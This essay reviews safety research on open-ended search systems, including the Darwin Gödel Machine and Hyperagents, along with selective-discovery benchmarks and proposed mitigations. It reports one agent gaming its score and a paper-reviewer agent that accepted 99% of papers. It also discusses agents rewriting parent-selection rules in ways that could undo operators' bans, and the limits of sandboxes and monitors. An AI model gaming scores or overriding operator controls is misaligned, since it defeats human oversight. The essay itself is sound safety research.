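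When people chose the parents, the search explored less. Maps of where the robots ended show far fewer of them in the large dead ends. Avoiding dead ends helped in these mazes, but the same habit would hinder the search in a problem like the finger trap, where the way out looks like a mistake.

People made about 30 choices per run, or roughly one for every 220 to 235 robots tested. They could steer the search with so few choices because the program did most of the exploring, but this also meant they saw only a small part of what it produced. Ecoffet and colleagues cite this line of work as evidence that human input can make a search more efficient, and propose testing whether it can also make the results safer. The maze experiment could not test safety because the maze contained nothing harmful to avoid.

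### Which problems may appear, and what the program deletes

POET's limits on difficulty save training time but discard courses that would have become useful later, unless the program happens to invent them again.

Limiting the problems can also widen a search, as it did when Faldor and colleagues' system filtered out tasks that a language model rated uninteresting. But such a filter also discards any task that the model rates uninteresting but that would have taught an agent something useful. Sheth and colleagues warn that such models of interest may not match human values, and that a search could then fill up with new but misleading results.

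The choice of test problems matters too, because an agent that behaves well in a simulator may fail outside it. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training POET's walkers in the usual simulator, then testing them after changing some of its physical constants, or in a second simulator with more realistic physics. This would reveal some failures without a physical robot, though only those that the second simulator can reproduce.

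Deletion is the least precise of these tools, and how much it harms the search depends heavily on the problem. A small archive was enough for novelty search in the hard maze but not on Salehi and colleagues' spiral. Deleting an unwanted solution also doesn't remove its descendants or what they inherited from it.

### Reaching some results without reaching others

In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a benchmark for a problem they call selective discovery. It uses the Innovation Engine, the system that bred images for 1,000 categories at once. The program would receive lists of wanted and unwanted categories and choose which images reproduce. It would have to find high-scoring images for all the wanted categories without ever finding one for an unwanted category. Finding one would count as a failure even if the program then deleted it.

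This is hardest when the unwanted category is a stepping stone to the wanted one. On Picbreeder, an image of an alien evolved into a race car. Suppose a search starts from a face, and "car" is the wanted category and "alien" the unwanted one. Suppose also that one in 20 mutations of the face gives a good alien, and one in 1,000 gives a good car, but one in 20 mutations of an alien gives a good car.

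A program that switches to breeding from the first alien it finds will need about 40 trials on average to get a car. If it is not allowed to breed from aliens, it will need about 1,000 trials, and about 50 of them will produce an alien. Banning unwanted images as parents therefore slows this search and can make it produce more unwanted images. To pass the benchmark, the program would also have to stop breeding from the face and find another route to the car, which may not exist.

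The benchmark forbids only high-scoring solutions, which leaves a loophole. A low-scoring alien might be enough of a stepping stone, as a low-scoring "echo" was on the way to a banjo sound. But mutating a low-scoring alien could also produce a high-scoring one, so every use of this route would risk producing a forbidden solution.

Ecoffet and colleagues suggest using the meanings of the categories to keep the search at a safe distance. Distance would give some warning when most goal switches are short, as in Mouret and Clune's neural networks, but very little otherwise, as in the test with 14 objectives.

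They also ask how much work it would take to guarantee a given level of confidence. A rough calculation suggests it could take a great deal. If 1,000 independent trials produce nothing unwanted, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate of unwanted results is below about three in 1,000. At that rate, a search of 300,000 trials could still produce 900 of them. A real search is harder to judge because the rate changes as its parents change.

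In a simpler version, novelty search must find as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever testing one that hits a wall. No run of either benchmark seems to be well known, though someone may have tested the same idea under another name.

### What the archive offers an overseer

A search that keeps only its latest result leaves little to examine when something goes wrong. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive links each agent to its parent and records the code changes and test results. Zhang and colleagues say this record lets people review the changes and return to an earlier version.

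Returning to an earlier agent is easy if the fault first appeared in the newest one, but an older fault may have spread to every descendant of the agent where it began. In the system's SWE-bench run, agent 24 introduced a better editing tool, and many later improvements built on it. If that agent had also contained a hidden flaw, the operators would have had to check or discard all its descendants.

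A record of each agent's parents can also miss some of what influenced it. In *Hyperagents*, the program that writes the next version can read the whole archive and its past results, so an idea can pass to an agent that doesn't descend from the one that introduced it. Zhang and colleagues also logged every prompt, tool call and output, so it should be possible to trace such an idea, though with much more work.

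The amount of material is another difficulty. One person could read the code changes from a run of 80 agents, but not inspect the results of 300,000 trials. Readable code helps, but Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could make an agent's logic too complex to understand. Ecoffet and colleagues have a similar concern about searches that invent new kinds of neural network, because existing interpretation methods often need manual analysis and are built for particular designs. They propose developing automatic methods that would work on unfamiliar designs.

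An archive that never deletes anything will keep its harmful entries. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives every stored agent some chance of reproducing so that the search can still build on any of them. An operator could set a suspect agent's chance to zero and keep the agent for study, but would lose any useful descendants it might have had. If a language model reads the archive, the operator would also have to hide the agent from the model, which could otherwise copy the suspect code into another lineage.

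### When agents can change the rules

How much control these records and rules give depends on which parts of the system its agents can rewrite:

| Part of the system | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents, main experiments | Hyperagents, parent-selection test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that does the task | Editable | Editable | Editable |
| Procedure for proposing improvements | Fixed | Editable | Editable |
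| Rule for choosing parents | Fixed | Fixed | Editable |
| Tests that score the agents | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

In the parent-selection test, the newest agent in the archive chose the next parents using its own version of the selection rule. At first, the rule picked parents at random. In every run, the agents soon replaced it with one that balanced high scores against a bonus for less-used parents. Some later versions also explored more when progress slowed.

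The average score on new paper-decision and robot-reward tasks was 0.491 with the editable rule for choosing parents, 0.428 with random choice throughout and 0.532 with the researchers' fixed rule. With only five runs of each version, none of the differences was statistically significant, so there is no evidence here that fixing the rule lowered performance. Zhang and colleagues say that fixing the outer parts of the system makes the experiments more stable and safer but limits how far the system can modify itself, and they would like future versions to change these parts too. An agent that controlled the choice of parents could undo an operator's decision to stop a suspect line from reproducing.

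In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, agents also ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can affect, with strict time limits and restricted network access. Zhang and colleagues monitored the scores and code changes, and did not use the resulting agents in real software projects. They found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour, although one agent in a separate experiment gamed its score. Nobody had to approve a modification before the system tested it, so human oversight meant watching the run and reviewing its records.

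*Hyperagents* adds limits on memory and computing power and gives its agents no general access to outside networks. Zhang and colleagues withheld the final test tasks from the agents throughout the search. They acknowledge that this prevents agents from seeing the test answers but not from gaming the scores used during training. They say such safeguards "may become increasingly strained or infeasible" as these systems grow more capable.

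One hyperagent caught a failure of its own. A version of its paper reviewer accepted 99% of papers and was right only 49% of the time. The hyperagent had written a check for this kind of bias, and accuracy rose to 63% after a correction. Such a check can find problems that show up in scores or predictions, but may miss a harm that nobody has thought to measure. As a stronger safeguard, Zhang and colleagues suggest a part of the system that can evaluate and halt the rest, and that no agent can modify.

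### Proposed mitigations and their evidence

Sheth and colleagues propose a longer list of mitigations, which they present as research directions rather than complete solutions. Much of the evidence they cite comes from systems with fixed tasks.

Human oversight has the most direct support. Picbreeder and Woolley's mazes show that people can direct a search by choosing what it builds on, but neither tested whether people would recognise a dangerous result. Because people can't examine everything, Sheth and colleagues suggest that lightweight automatic monitors screen every result and pass suspicious ones to a more capable supervisor. This would reduce the workload, but the supervisor would never see anything the monitors missed.

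They also suggest overseers that evolve alongside the system. Such overseers might keep up better with new kinds of results, but people would then have to predict and supervise two changing systems instead of one.

A complexity budget would limit how much each result could differ from the last, or how complicated it could become. It would give people more time to understand each change, but would exclude any improvement that needs a large jump. Sheth and colleagues cite no experiment with such a budget in an open-ended search. They also point out that small changes can have cascading effects, which is a reason to doubt that limiting the size of each step would be enough. Many small edits can add up to a very different program, and even one can remove a safety check.

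Fixed principles could also steer the search, with a language model judging whether each result complies. The cited evidence is work in which models reasoned effectively about whether something followed a policy. This is promising for rules that people can state clearly, but it doesn't show that a model would recognise a violation in a new kind of program.

They also propose updating an agent's safety training as the agent changes, but acknowledge that existing methods were mainly for systems with limited tasks and can't provide feedback throughout an open-ended run. The case for continuous testing is clearer, because an approval can go out of date. Quality-diversity search has already helped to find prompts that make a language model misbehave. This is evidence that an archive can expose faults in another system, but testing a search that is still changing is harder.

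Sheth and colleagues argue more generally that safety, speed and novelty form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two must worsen the third. Their example is the collection of add-on skills for the OpenClaw agent software, which reportedly had more than 5,400 skills within 60 days of launch. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. This fits the idea that rapid growth can outpace security, but one case cannot show that the trade-off is unavoidable. Safeguards also differ in how much they hinder a search. Approving every new behaviour by hand would slow each step, while a sandbox restricts what a program can affect but may let the search try almost any code inside it.
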